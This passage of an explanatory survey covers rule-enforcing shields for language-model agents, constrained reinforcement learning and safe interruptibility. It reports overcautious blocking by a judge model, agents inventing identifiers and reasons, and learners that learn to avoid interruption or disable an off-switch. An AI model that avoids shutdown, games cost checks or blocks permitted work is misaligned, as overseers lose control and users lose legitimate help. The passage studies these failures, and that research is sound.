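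Conformance is the share of runs whose finished record satisfies the specified policies, which the team translated into Agent-C's formal language. The theorem implies a score of 100 per cent, so getting that score is good evidence that the software works. But the score could be 100 per cent even if the team mistranslated a rule, and an agent that did nothing would also conform perfectly. Utility is more informative because it also depends on the benchmark's own test of whether the task was completed. Utility rose in every row of the table.

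One of Agent-C's published rules omits part of the policy it translates. The retail policy requires a refund to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formal condition accepts the original method or any payment identifier containing the text "gift_card". It does not require the card to exist or to belong to the customer. Agent-C can therefore enforce its rule correctly and still allow a refund that violates the policy, though another check, perhaps inside the refund tool, might block it.

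A similar gap affects rules that require the customer's consent. Kamath and colleagues added a tool that only records the customer's approval. If an agent called this tool without asking the customer, the record would still satisfy the rule.

### Guidance as well as blocking

A shield that only blocks can leave an agent stuck. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight-booking task guarded by DynaGuard, an earlier system in which a language model judges each call the agent makes. The judge wrongly required the user's confirmation even for read-only searches and blocked 50 calls in a row, so the agent never booked anything. Besides blocking calls, the paper's own shield, also called MENTOR and released in October 2026, tracks unfinished duties and suggests a permitted next call.

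Three language-model agents turn a company's manual into formal rules. One writes the formulas, another makes up example runs and marks each as compliant or not, and the third settles disagreements. An ordinary program checks whether the formulas classify the runs the same way, and the process repeats until they match or it reaches a fixed limit. A match is evidence that the formulas are right but does not prove it, since all three agents could misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

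MENTOR then solves a game like the water tank's to find which calls would make a violation unavoidable and which would bring the task closer to completion. An SMT solver checks the details of each call and can correct them. In one task, the manual allowed business class on a short flight only for an urgent reason, and unshielded agents often invented one. MENTOR blocked the business-class request and suggested the same booking in economy.

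A task passes only if all five separate runs succeed. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed without and with MENTOR in four domains of MANTRA, a benchmark from the same team.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini: without / with | Claude Haiku 4.5: without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62 / 77 | 64 / 72 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49 / 63 | 58 / 72 |
| Retail | 21 / 40 | 23 / 26 |
| Airline | 34 / 61 | 55 / 64 |

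The standard errors are 5 to 8 percentage points, so the smallest gains could be noise. Weak agents improve much more. On AgentOrca, a benchmark from another group, the small open model Llama 3.1 went from passing none of the banking tasks to passing 76 per cent of them.

These figures are lower than Agent-C's 100 per cent partly because the test is harder. The agent must finish the task in all five attempts, and the benchmark's own evaluator decides whether it complied, so errors in MENTOR's translation can lower the score. MENTOR also deliberately makes an exception to its rules on MANTRA by letting the agent end a task after 25 calls, even if a duty is still open.

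An independent evaluator can also miss errors. In another benchmark, SOP-Bench, agents had to look up a patient's details and use them to register the patient. The evaluator did not check what the agents entered. Anand and colleagues found that in 68 per cent of an unshielded Qwen3 agent's supposedly successful runs, the registration did not match the lookups.

Anand and colleagues say their method is limited mainly by the translation, the labelling model and free text. Their translation loop needs a strong model and does not guarantee correctness. A Qwen3 agent passed 64 per cent of the Operations tasks on all three attempts when Claude Opus 5 wrote the rules, but only 34 per cent when Qwen3.8 wrote them.

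The labelling model can matter even more. In the Sneaky Sasquatch domain, the same agent passed 80 per cent of tasks when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels and 5 per cent when Qwen3 did. In retail, changing the labelling model made little difference. The scores do not separate unsafe actions from unfinished tasks, so they don't show how many bad labels allowed harmful actions. A small model trained on GPT-4.1's labels came close to GPT-4.1 in most tests, which suggests that labelling is manageable where good examples are available.

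MENTOR does not check what an agent writes to people. It could block an unauthorized refund, but it couldn't stop the agent from telling a customer that the refund had gone through, or from revealing another customer's address. Anand and colleagues therefore consider it unsuitable for settings that require conversation with people, which would include most customer service.

### How often translations are right

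*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, identifies translating text into formulas as the bottleneck for the whole approach. Language models are good at producing formulas with valid syntax, and the leading models succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. There is much less evidence on whether the formulas keep the meaning of the original text.

The review reports results from Planetarium, a benchmark in which a model translates a description of a planning problem into a formal planning language. GPT-4o's output was syntactically valid 96.1 per cent of the time but described the right problem only 24.8 per cent of the time. The best model with extra training on the task did so 34.2 per cent of the time.

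Those results are a poor estimate of how often a current system would mistranslate a refund policy. The task was to describe planning problems, not safety rules, and GPT-4o is several generations old. It also had only one attempt, without the testing and revision in MENTOR's loop. The results still show that valid syntax is almost no evidence of correct meaning, which matters because syntax is the easiest thing to check automatically.

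Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of nine principal claims with GRADE, a scheme that medical researchers developed for judging bodies of evidence. They give seven the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. These include the translation figures and the finding of 100 per cent conformance in closed domains. They usually rate a claim this low because it rests on one or two studies, in a narrow setting, with no independent replication.

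### Blocked actions and safe tasks

In *The Verifier Tax*, the source of the John Doe example, a safety check blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both successfully and safely. Dantas and colleagues call this result the most consequential in their review, and it has another of the "Very Low" ratings.

Sah and colleagues ran two small open models, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, through the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. Some agents acted directly, while others had to submit each action to a verifier, which was the same language model with different instructions. These agents could revise a rejected action up to three times. One version of the verifier also received explicit safety rules. An auditing program then searched the records of all 2,970 conversations for violations.

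Safe completion was rare even without a verifier, so blocking did not cause the low rate. Depending on the model and domain, the agents completed between 0 and 2.6 per cent of tasks safely with no verifier, and between 0 and 4.7 per cent with the verifier that had explicit rules. The overall completion rate, counting unsafe successes, was about the same in both cases and never exceeded 29 per cent. The verifier roughly doubled the computation and made little difference to the outcome.

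The main reason was invented identifiers, which the audit found in 93.7 per cent of the larger model's retail conversations. The verifier in effect applied a different rule from the audit. Its instructions told it to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity, because the agent needs such a search to verify anyone, and a lookup of "John Doe" is such a search. Verifiers issued only about 1.2 rejections per conversation across the study, too few for the 94 per cent figure to have included all the invented identifiers.

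Dantas and colleagues instead attribute the result to blocked agents looking for another unsafe route. That may happen, but the study is weak evidence for it, because agents also invented identifiers when nothing had blocked them. Agents did struggle to recover after a rejection, however. In retail, they completed the task in only 6 to 17 per cent of the conversations in which the verifier had rejected something.

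The result is therefore weak evidence about shields that check formal rules. On the same benchmark, Agent-C raised the share of tasks completed within its rules, probably because it steers the model towards a permitted call. The two studies used different models and definitions of a violation, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Sah and colleagues propose that a program should reject any identifier that has not already appeared in the session, which would suit a formal shield well. This check would have stopped the John Doe lookup without relying on a language model's judgement.

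### The case for enforcing rules outside the model

Supporters of formal shields can point out that in these failures, the shield never failed to enforce a correct rule when it had correct facts. An instruction in an agent's prompt doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the refund policy in its prompt but still tried to send a refund to a different account when a customer insisted. A customer can't argue away a rule in a separate program, because the program doesn't process the customer's arguments.

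*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, extends this reasoning to agents in general. It recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, so that security does not depend on the model behaving well. The guarantee then holds only if the check covers every route to the protected resource. For instance, a perfect check on the refund tool achieves little if the agent can also run commands that edit the payments database. Enforcing a policy also does not establish that the policy captures what people intended, which the paper lists as an open research problem.

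Automatic translation is making formal rules easier to produce. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C's retail rules from the plain-language policy. With a small Qwen3 agent, these gave the same conformance and utility as the handwritten rules. This was a single test in one domain. Mistranslated rules that were too strict would probably have reduced the number of completed tasks, but ones that were too lax might have gone unnoticed.

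In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used language models to translate a policy into Cedar, a language for access rules. The policy has 88 rules for agents that handle medical records, and an earlier team had coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues also added some restrictions from that team's software. They then replayed recorded runs in which the agents had broken none of the 23 hand-coded rules. The Cedar rules would have blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs and 42 of 49 in which the prompt tried to provoke a violation.

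The broader coverage is a gain, but the experiment did not measure how much useful work the rules would still allow. Across the versions of the test, the rules blocked 94 to 100 per cent of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record. A rule set that prohibited every change would score at least as well. Cedar also keeps no history of earlier calls, so a rule such as "verify before refunding" needs another component to store the result of the verification. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch the protection off entirely if generated rules are too strict.

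## Cost limits in reinforcement learning, from tables to neural networks

A shield checks every action before the agent takes it, so it needs a rule or a model that distinguishes safe actions from unsafe ones. Engineers often have neither, but they can still measure harm when it happens, for instance by counting how often a robot touches something fragile. A constrained MDP adds one or more such measures to an MDP as cost functions and limits the expected total of each. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that stay within every limit.

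For a finite MDP with known transition probabilities, a standard algorithm exactly solves the problem of maximizing reward within a cost limit. For neural networks, the cost bound in the best-known guarantee can be higher than any cost the agent could incur, and stronger guarantees need extra assumptions.

### The finite case

Suppose a delivery robot chooses once per trip between two routes. The shortcut earns a reward of 10 but has a 20 per cent chance of a collision, while the detour earns 6 and is safe. A collision costs 1, and the expected cost per trip may not exceed 0.05.

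Let x be the share of trips on which the robot takes the shortcut. Its expected reward is 10x + 6(1 − x), or 6 + 4x, and its expected cost is 0.2x. The cost limit caps x at 0.25, which gives an expected reward of 7. The best policy therefore chooses at random, taking the shortcut on one trip in four on average. A finite MDP without cost limits always has a best policy that makes a fixed choice in each state, but a cost limit can make randomness necessary.

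This was easy because the reward and the cost are both linear in x. The same is true of an MDP with many states if the unknowns are state-action frequencies. The frequency x(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The total reward is the sum of x(s, a) × r(s, a) over all pairs, and the total cost is the sum of x(s, a) × c(s, a). The frequencies must also be ones that the environment can produce, so for every state s′

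Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving there from s after action a. The equation requires the agent to act in each state exactly as often as it arrives there. Maximizing a linear quantity under linear conditions is a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly. To recover the policy, one divides each frequency x(s, a) by the total for its state, which gives the probability of choosing a in s.

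The programme has one unknown for each state-action pair, so it is limited to problems small enough for a table.

Even an exact solution can allow rare disasters, because a bound in expectation limits only the average. The delivery robot satisfies its limit on average, but its risk is four times the permitted level every time it takes the shortcut.

### Penalties that adapt during training

Lagrangian methods apply a cost limit to a neural network by subtracting a penalty of λ per unit of cost from the reward. The shortcut is then worth 10 − 0.2λ and the detour is worth 6. The robot always prefers the shortcut when λ is below 20 and never takes it when λ is above 20. At exactly 20 the two are worth the same, so taking the shortcut one time in four scores no better than any other mix.

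A fixed penalty is therefore hard to set, because a small change can reverse the agent's behaviour. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, saw this in a simulated four-legged robot rewarded for running in a circle wider than its safe zone. The robot learned to run but accumulated massive costs when the penalty was 1, and it kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward when the penalty was 5.

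Lagrangian methods adjust λ as they learn instead of fixing it in advance, raising it when the measured cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. In the delivery example, λ may swing back and forth around 20, so the robot's average cost ends up near the limit while many of its individual policies exceed it. Such methods can converge to a policy that satisfies the limit, but they don't guarantee that the policies used along the way will. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against confusing them with a hard safety filter and notes that physical systems often need further safeguards.

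### Constrained Policy Optimization and its bound

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training, not just the final one, to satisfy the cost limit at least approximately. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), uses cost advantages to predict a new policy's cost before the agent follows it. An action's cost advantage is the extra future cost to expect if the agent takes that action once and then returns to its current policy. CPO averages the advantages of the new policy's actions over the states that the current policy visits, multiplies the average by 1/(1 − γ), and adds the result to the current policy's cost.

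This prediction contains an error, because the new policy will visit different states. CPO limits the error by searching only within a trust region, which contains the policies that differ little from the current one. More precisely, their Kullback–Leibler divergence from it, averaged over the visited states, may be at most δ. Within that region, CPO picks the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the limit d. Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost of the new policy is then at most

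d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the size of the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99, the step size δ is 0.01 and ε is 1. The permitted excess is then 0.141 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99), which is 100. The bound is therefore vacuous, because the excess it permits is about 14 times the largest possible total cost.

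The large number comes from dividing by (1 − γ) twice. The first division accounts for costs adding up over a long future, and the second for the way a small change in behaviour can lead the agent into different states, where its behaviour changes again. Reducing the permitted excess to 10 with ε still at 1 would require a δ of about 0.0000005, some 20,000 times smaller than before.

That calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because ε also tends to fall as the two policies become more alike. But the trust region limits the average policy change over visited states, whereas ε is a maximum over all states, so the trust region doesn't control ε directly.

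Achiam and colleagues also derive an update with a tighter guarantee. It penalizes every change of policy, and they prove that it keeps every later policy within the limit if the first one is. The proof covers neural networks as well as tables. They do not use this update because, with a discount factor close to 1, the penalty is so large that the steps would be too small to be practical.

The algorithm they implemented also differs from the one in the theorem. It uses linear approximations of the predicted reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the divergence, all estimated from samples. It then shortens any proposed step until the sampled estimates meet the constraints. If no acceptable step exists, it takes a recovery step that only lowers the cost. For extra margin, Achiam and colleagues added to the cost a learned prediction of whether the agent would soon enter an unsafe state.

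The results were much better than the bound. CPO kept costs close to the limit for a simulated point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid. A Lagrangian method usually reached the limit by the end, but it overshot on the way, with a spike in cost for the four-legged robot. Most of these costs included the extra margin. Without the margin, CPO came close to satisfying the limit but sometimes exceeded it.

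### Safety Gym

Results differed on harder tests. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) measures progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train, and Goodall and Belardinelli later tested their learned shield on it. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, compared CPO with Lagrangian methods on Safety Gym's 18 constrained environments. In each environment, a point robot, a car or a four-legged robot called "Doggo" reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box among hazards. The layout changes in every episode, so the agent cannot memorize a safe route.

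Each step with an unsafe interaction added 1 to the cost, and the limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. The table shows results at the end of training relative to PPO, a standard training algorithm that ignored the costs. "Excess cost" is the cost above the limit. TRPO is the trust-region algorithm that CPO builds on.

| Algorithm | Reward | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1 | 1 |
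| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

CPO removed less than half of the excess, while the simpler Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's result to its approximation errors and infer that the new environments were harder than those of 2017. However, they left out the learned prediction that had given CPO its margin, and they caution that their hand-tuned settings may not show any algorithm at its best. The Lagrangian methods gave up reward for safety, and with Doggo they earned almost none.

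An agent that satisfied this limit could still spend 25 steps of every episode in a hazard. It would also have made many mistakes while learning. Ray and colleagues point out that algorithms without a model or a memory of past data have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, add that the usual cost signal makes this worse, because it is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 right beside it, which gives the agent no warning that danger is near.

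### Benchmarks since 2025

The older algorithms rank differently across newer comparisons. *SB-TRPO* (2025) introduces a method that aims for episodes with no violations and tests it against both earlier approaches. The table shows the share of safe episodes and a reward score for two navigation tasks.

| Algorithm | Point Goal: safe / reward | Car Goal: safe / reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 47% / 1.3 | 45% / 1.2 |
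| CPO | 86% / −1.3 | 82% / −0.73 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% / 1.6 | 66% / 1.4 |

This time CPO was the safest of the three but failed at the task, whereas in 2019 it had earned high rewards but broken the limit. These opposite results suggest that the settings and the strictness of the limit matter as much as the algorithm. SB-TRPO had the best balance between safety and task performance, but about a third of its episodes still contained a violation.

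The same results show that the average cost can be within the limit even when some episodes far exceed it. CPO's average cost on Point Goal was 9.3 per episode, well below Safety Gym's limit of 25. Since 86 per cent of episodes had no cost, the remaining 14 per cent must have averaged about 66.

The best recent figures are considerably better. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports violation rates below 0.5 per cent on a car task and a Doggo task, with rewards close to those of the best competing methods. This is real progress over 2019, because the Doggo moves about while staying within its limit. Violation rates fell quickly during early training on the car task, but became low only towards the end on the Doggo task. On another task, with a racing car, the method traded reward for fewer violations.

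Navigation may also be a favourable case, because a small change in steering angle usually changes the result only slightly. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) tested eight algorithms on industrial planning problems, such as scheduling power stations or blending raw materials to a required quality. TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty did best, but it stayed within the cost limit in only five environments, and CPO did so in four. In three environments, no algorithm came within 35 per cent of the best possible reward while keeping violations under the limit.

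Ramanujam and colleagues could measure that gap because conventional optimization software solves the deterministic versions exactly and obeys every constraint. The learning algorithms therefore have difficulty with these problems even when an exact solution can be computed. This is probably because many of the decisions are discrete. A tiny change in the network's output may start a different task on a machine and make the rest of the schedule infeasible. CPO's straight-line approximations and the gradual adjustment of a Lagrangian penalty both work best when costs change smoothly.

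### Zero violation in a table

Theorists have meanwhile proved much stronger guarantees, starting with the tabular case. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that starts without knowing the transition probabilities, rewards or costs. For earlier algorithms in this setting, theorists had proved only that the total violation over K episodes grows no faster than roughly √K, so it could keep growing for as long as the agent kept learning.

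Liu and colleagues reduce the violation to zero if the agent begins with a strictly safe policy, one whose expected cost is below the limit by a known margin. Their algorithm estimates rewards optimistically, which encourages the agent to explore, and costs pessimistically, which keeps it safe. It uses the known safe policy until its estimates are good enough, then solves a linear programme in every episode to find the policy with the best optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it uses satisfies the true limit. The total reward it loses compared with the best safe policy grows in proportion to √K, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

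The pessimism can last a long time. For a state-action pair that the agent has tried N times at a given step, the algorithm adds (1 + H|S|)√(Z/N) to the estimated cost, where H is the number of steps in an episode, |S| is the number of states and Z grows slowly with the size of the problem. With three states, two actions, ten steps, ten million episodes and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the addition falls below 0.1 only after about 2.8 million tries, even though no single step can cost more than 1. These are worst-case constants, and a less cautious algorithm might do well in practice, but the proof would not cover it.

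Liu and colleagues prove that if the agent knows only that a strictly safe policy exists and what its cost is, the total violation stays below a constant however many episodes follow. Some violation is hard to avoid because the agent has to find out by trial which policies are safe. Their measure sums the differences from the limit over all episodes before checking whether the total is positive, so an episode below the limit can make up for one above it.

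"Zero violation" in these theorems means that each policy's expected cost stays within the limit. The delivery robot that takes the shortcut on one trip in four has zero violation in this sense, even though it collides on one trip in twenty.

### From tables to linear features

The linear programme becomes impractical when there are many states. In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) replace it with a method whose computing time does not depend on the number of states. They prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent uses stays within the limit on expected cost. An earlier algorithm for the same setting needed computing time that grew as K^H and did not rule out violations.

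Their algorithm balances reward and safety with a single number, λ. For each λ it computes a policy that usually prefers actions with a high optimistic reward and a low pessimistic cost, with more weight on cost as λ increases. It then searches for a small λ that keeps the pessimistic cost within the limit, halving the search interval at each step. If even the largest λ fails, the agent falls back on a policy already known to be safe. Kitamura and colleagues prove that the number of these fallbacks grows only with the logarithm of K, so the agent doesn't rely on the safe policy indefinitely.

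The theorem assumes that the environment is a linear MDP, in which a known list of d features describes each state-action pair, and the rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in those features. It also requires a finite set of actions and a safe policy with a positive margin. A neural network learns its own features during training, and nothing ensures that the real environment is linear in them. If it isn't, the pessimistic estimate may be too low and the guarantee no longer applies.

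The bound on lost reward is also loose. Without constants and logarithms, it is √(d⁵H⁸K) divided by the safety margin. With ten features (d), ten steps per episode (H) and a margin of 1, this is about 3.2 million × √K. The agent can lose at most 10 per episode, so the bound only falls below the maximum possible loss after about 100 billion episodes (K). The safety guarantee, however, holds from the first episode.

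A stricter form of safety limits the cost of every step. Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove that an agent in a linear MDP can respect such a limit throughout learning, with high probability. The guarantee requires the agent to know a safe action in every state, which resembles the realizability condition for shields. Amani and colleagues suggest that a company's current practice could supply these actions. But a limit on each step can be too cautious. Kitamura and colleagues give the example of a drone, which may use a lot of energy for a moment as long as its battery lasts the whole flight.

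### Lyapunov functions

A limit on the whole episode is hard to enforce because its effect on any single decision is unclear. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a separate condition for each state. They borrow the idea of a Lyapunov function from control theory, where it tracks the energy that a system keeps losing. Here the function L gives each state an allowance for future cost, much like the risk allowances of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. The allowance of the starting state may not exceed the overall limit, and in every state

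immediate cost + expected allowance of the next state ≤ L(current state)

For example, if an agent with an allowance of 2 stands on an obstacle that costs 1, the allowances of its next states must average at most 1. Adding up these conditions along the route shows that the expected total cost cannot exceed the starting allowance.

In a finite MDP with a known model, Chow and colleagues use this to improve a policy step by step. If the first policy satisfies the limit, so does every later one. The neural network versions must learn the allowances, and they keep these properties only if the approximation errors are small. Small errors can add up. If the condition fails by 0.05 at each of 200 steps, the total cost can exceed the limit by 10.

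In the experiments, an agent tried to reach a goal on a 25-by-25 grid, with a limit of either one or five obstacles crossed on average. Once the algorithm found a safe policy, its policies stayed safe for the rest of training, even with networks given only an image of the grid. The Lagrangian methods were more likely to break the limit. Chow and colleagues started the networks from a random policy, so the theorem's requirement of a safe starting policy was not met. The good results are therefore evidence about how the method performs in a small world.

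Marchesini and colleagues doubt that such guarantees extend to deep networks when the agent has no model of its environment. They argue that using networks to approximate policies and values departs from the theory behind the algorithms, and that this applies to their own method too. As a partial remedy, they use formal verification after training to check specific properties, such as whether a robot will ever drive forward when an obstacle is directly ahead.

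### When the cost is a learned score

In all the results so far, the agent received the true cost, perhaps with random noise. Critics object that somebody still has to define that cost, so constrained reinforcement learning only moves the problem of specifying good behaviour. Ray and colleagues reply that cost functions can be learned from human judgements, as reward functions can. They conjecture that costs may even be easier to learn than rewards. A learned cost for "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever a robot is building, while a learned reward for assembling one product is of little use for another. Their experiments did not test this, because Safety Gym's costs are hand-written.

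Language models need learned costs because nobody can list every harmful answer in advance. Ray and colleagues mention misleading answers about medical emergencies as one harm constraints might prevent. To apply a cost limit, a developer can ask people to judge a sample of answers, train a cost model to predict their judgements, and use a Lagrangian penalty to keep the average predicted cost below a threshold.

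CPO's bound was loose because a new policy leads the agent into new states. This does not happen with a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, because in this simple setting its prompts come from users and do not depend on its policy. Each episode ends after one decision, which corresponds to γ = 0, so the formula for the permitted excess gives zero. The limit on the predicted cost can then hold exactly, apart from errors from sampling and the practical approximations.

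However, that guarantee covers the prediction and not the harm. If c is the true cost of an answer and ĉ is the predicted cost, then

average c = average ĉ + average (c − ĉ)

where each average is over the answers that the trained model gives. Training keeps the first term on the right below the threshold but does nothing to control the second. Suppose the cost model overlooks one kind of confident but dangerous medical advice, which makes up 0.1 per cent of the answers in its test set. If a dangerous answer costs 1, this gap adds only 0.001 to the average error. But if the reward favours confident advice, training may increase its share to 30 per cent. The true average cost is then at least 0.3, while the predicted cost can remain below a threshold of 0.01.

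Developers could exclude this outcome if they knew that the cost model never underestimates any answer's cost by more than some small amount. Such uniform accuracy can take an impractical number of samples, as Berner and colleagues proved for neural networks in general. Developers could instead limit how much training raises the probability of any answer. If no answer becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the test set, the hidden harm can grow at most tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01. A trust region like CPO's does not ensure this, because it restricts only the average change in each update, and many small updates can add up to a large change.

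An agent that makes many tool calls has both difficulties. Its actions affect which situations it meets next, so CPO's bound is loose again, and errors in the predicted cost accumulate over the episode. If the cost model underestimates the cost of each call by up to 0.01, the true expected cost of a fifty-call episode can be 0.5 higher than predicted.

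## Safe interruptibility, from Q-learning to policy gradients

A cost limit covers only the harms that someone has thought to measure. For other harms, an operator can watch the agent and press a stop button. But if interruptions reduce its reward, an agent that is still learning may learn to avoid them or disable the button. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proves that some learning algorithms do not develop this tendency. The proof covers Q-learning with a table, but not neural networks or policy gradients, the family of methods that developers mostly use for reinforcement learning on language models.

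### Interruptions as overridden actions

Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and an operator must then shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Although the designers chose the right rewards, the interruptions change the task by lowering the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

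The proposed remedy treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, not as an event in its environment. A function I specifies which situations call for an interruption, and a fallback policy, such as "stop all motion", determines the agent's actions during the interruption. A number θ between 0 and 1 limits how often interruptions take effect. The agent follows the fallback policy with probability θ × I and its own policy the rest of the time.

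An algorithm is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and fallback policy, there is a schedule for θ, rising to 1, under which the agent's own policy becomes optimal for the task without interruptions. The agent then eventually acts as if nobody will interrupt it again, no matter how often it has been interrupted before, and gains nothing by avoiding or seeking interruptions.

The definition gives the agent no reason to protect the stop button. If the shortest route to a box runs over the button's cable, a safely interruptible robot may still cut the cable.

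### Two update rules

Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, keeps the same kind of table. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the two algorithms update the entry Q(s, a) as follows, where α is the learning rate.

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, ·)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

In its update, Q-learning uses the best entry for the next state, while Sarsa uses the entry for a′, the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning is therefore off-policy. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the behaviour it follows, including interruptions.

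In a simplified version of the warehouse, the robot stands at the door and can sort boxes for an immediate reward of 0.6 or go out for 0. Outside, it can carry a box in for 1 or return empty-handed for 0. When it rains, the operator's override makes it return empty-handed. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the two entries for the outside state are already correct. The table shows the value each algorithm moves its "go out" entry towards.

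| What happens outside | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| No rain, and the robot carries a box | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Rain, and the override sends it back | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.45 |

Q-learning assigns a value of 0.9 to going out and 0.6 to sorting, so the robot keeps going out. Sarsa assigns 0.45 to going out, so the robot stays in.

The same reasoning proves the general case. Interruptions affect which entries Q-learning updates and how often, but not the values it moves them towards. As long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the table converges to the values for the uninterrupted task. Sarsa converges to different values, which are correct for the interrupted task. Staying indoors earns more with the interruptions, so an agent that maximizes the reward it will actually receive should avoid the rain.

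A small change fixes Sarsa. In Orseau and Armstrong's variant, Safe-Sarsa, the update draws a′ from the agent's own policy even when the override makes the agent take a different action. When the robot is outside, its own policy is to carry a box, so the update uses 0.9 in the rain too.

### What the proof requires

The theorem assumes the usual conditions for Q-learning to converge, including that the agent tries every state-action pair infinitely often. It also assumes a finite MDP with bounded rewards, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Finally, the agent must explore less and less often, so that in the limit it always picks the action with the highest value.

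Interruptions can prevent necessary exploration. If an override always stops a robot at the edge of a platform, the robot never learns the value of stepping off. The proof therefore requires θ to stay below 1 during training. One schedule that works sets θ to 1 − c′/√n on the nth visit to a state, where c′ is a constant no greater than 1. With c′ = 1, the agent ignores 10 per cent of interruptions on its hundredth visit and 1 per cent on its ten-thousandth. A smaller c′ makes the override more reliable but slows exploration. The proof relies on the override sometimes failing, which is a serious drawback for a robot near a real drop.

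The result, like Q-learning's convergence theorem, holds only in the limit, so an agent might still learn to avoid interruptions before its Q-table is accurate.

Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealized agent that learns in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run that agent, but the proof shows that safe interruptibility does not require finitely many states. The proof for Q-learning, which computers can run, assumes finitely many states.

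### When states share a weight

As Baird's counterexample showed, off-policy learning can diverge once states share weights. Hanna, in a lecture at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gives a simpler example with two states whose estimated values are w and 2w. The first state leads to the second and all rewards are zero, so the correct value of w is 0. If the learner updates only the first state, it moves w towards the discounted estimate for the second:

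w ← w + α(γ × 2w − w) = w × [1 + α(2γ − 1)]

When γ is greater than 1/2, the factor in brackets is greater than 1 and w grows without limit. With Hanna's numbers, a starting value of w = 10, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098, so w is about 115,000 after a hundred updates.

Updating the second state as well can prevent this. If the episode ends there with a reward of zero, each such update multiplies w by 1 − 4α, or 0.6. These updates outweigh the growth if they make up at least about 15 per cent of the total. In a table, the second state's entry would converge however rarely the agent visited that state, as long as it never stopped visiting.

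Interruptions can make the necessary updates rare. Suppose an operator interrupts the agent whenever it reaches the second state. The agent then learns mostly about the fallback action there, and seldom about the action whose estimate it uses to update the first state. Updates to that estimate become rarer as θ approaches 1. An interruption schedule that is harmless for a tabular learner can therefore make a learner with shared weights diverge.

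Divergence is possible but not inevitable. Van Hasselt, Doron and Strub (2018) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* that several algorithms learn successfully even though they combine all the properties that can cause it. Safe interruptibility has to be tested for such algorithms because the tabular proof no longer establishes it.

### The off-switch gridworld

Leike and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2017. Their agent had to cross a small grid to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step. The direct route led through a cell where, half the time, an interruption held the agent in place until the episode ended after 100 steps. A short detour led to a button that disabled the interruptions.

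Two neural-network agents trained for a million steps each. A2C, an on-policy algorithm that uses policy gradients, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored it, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory would predict.

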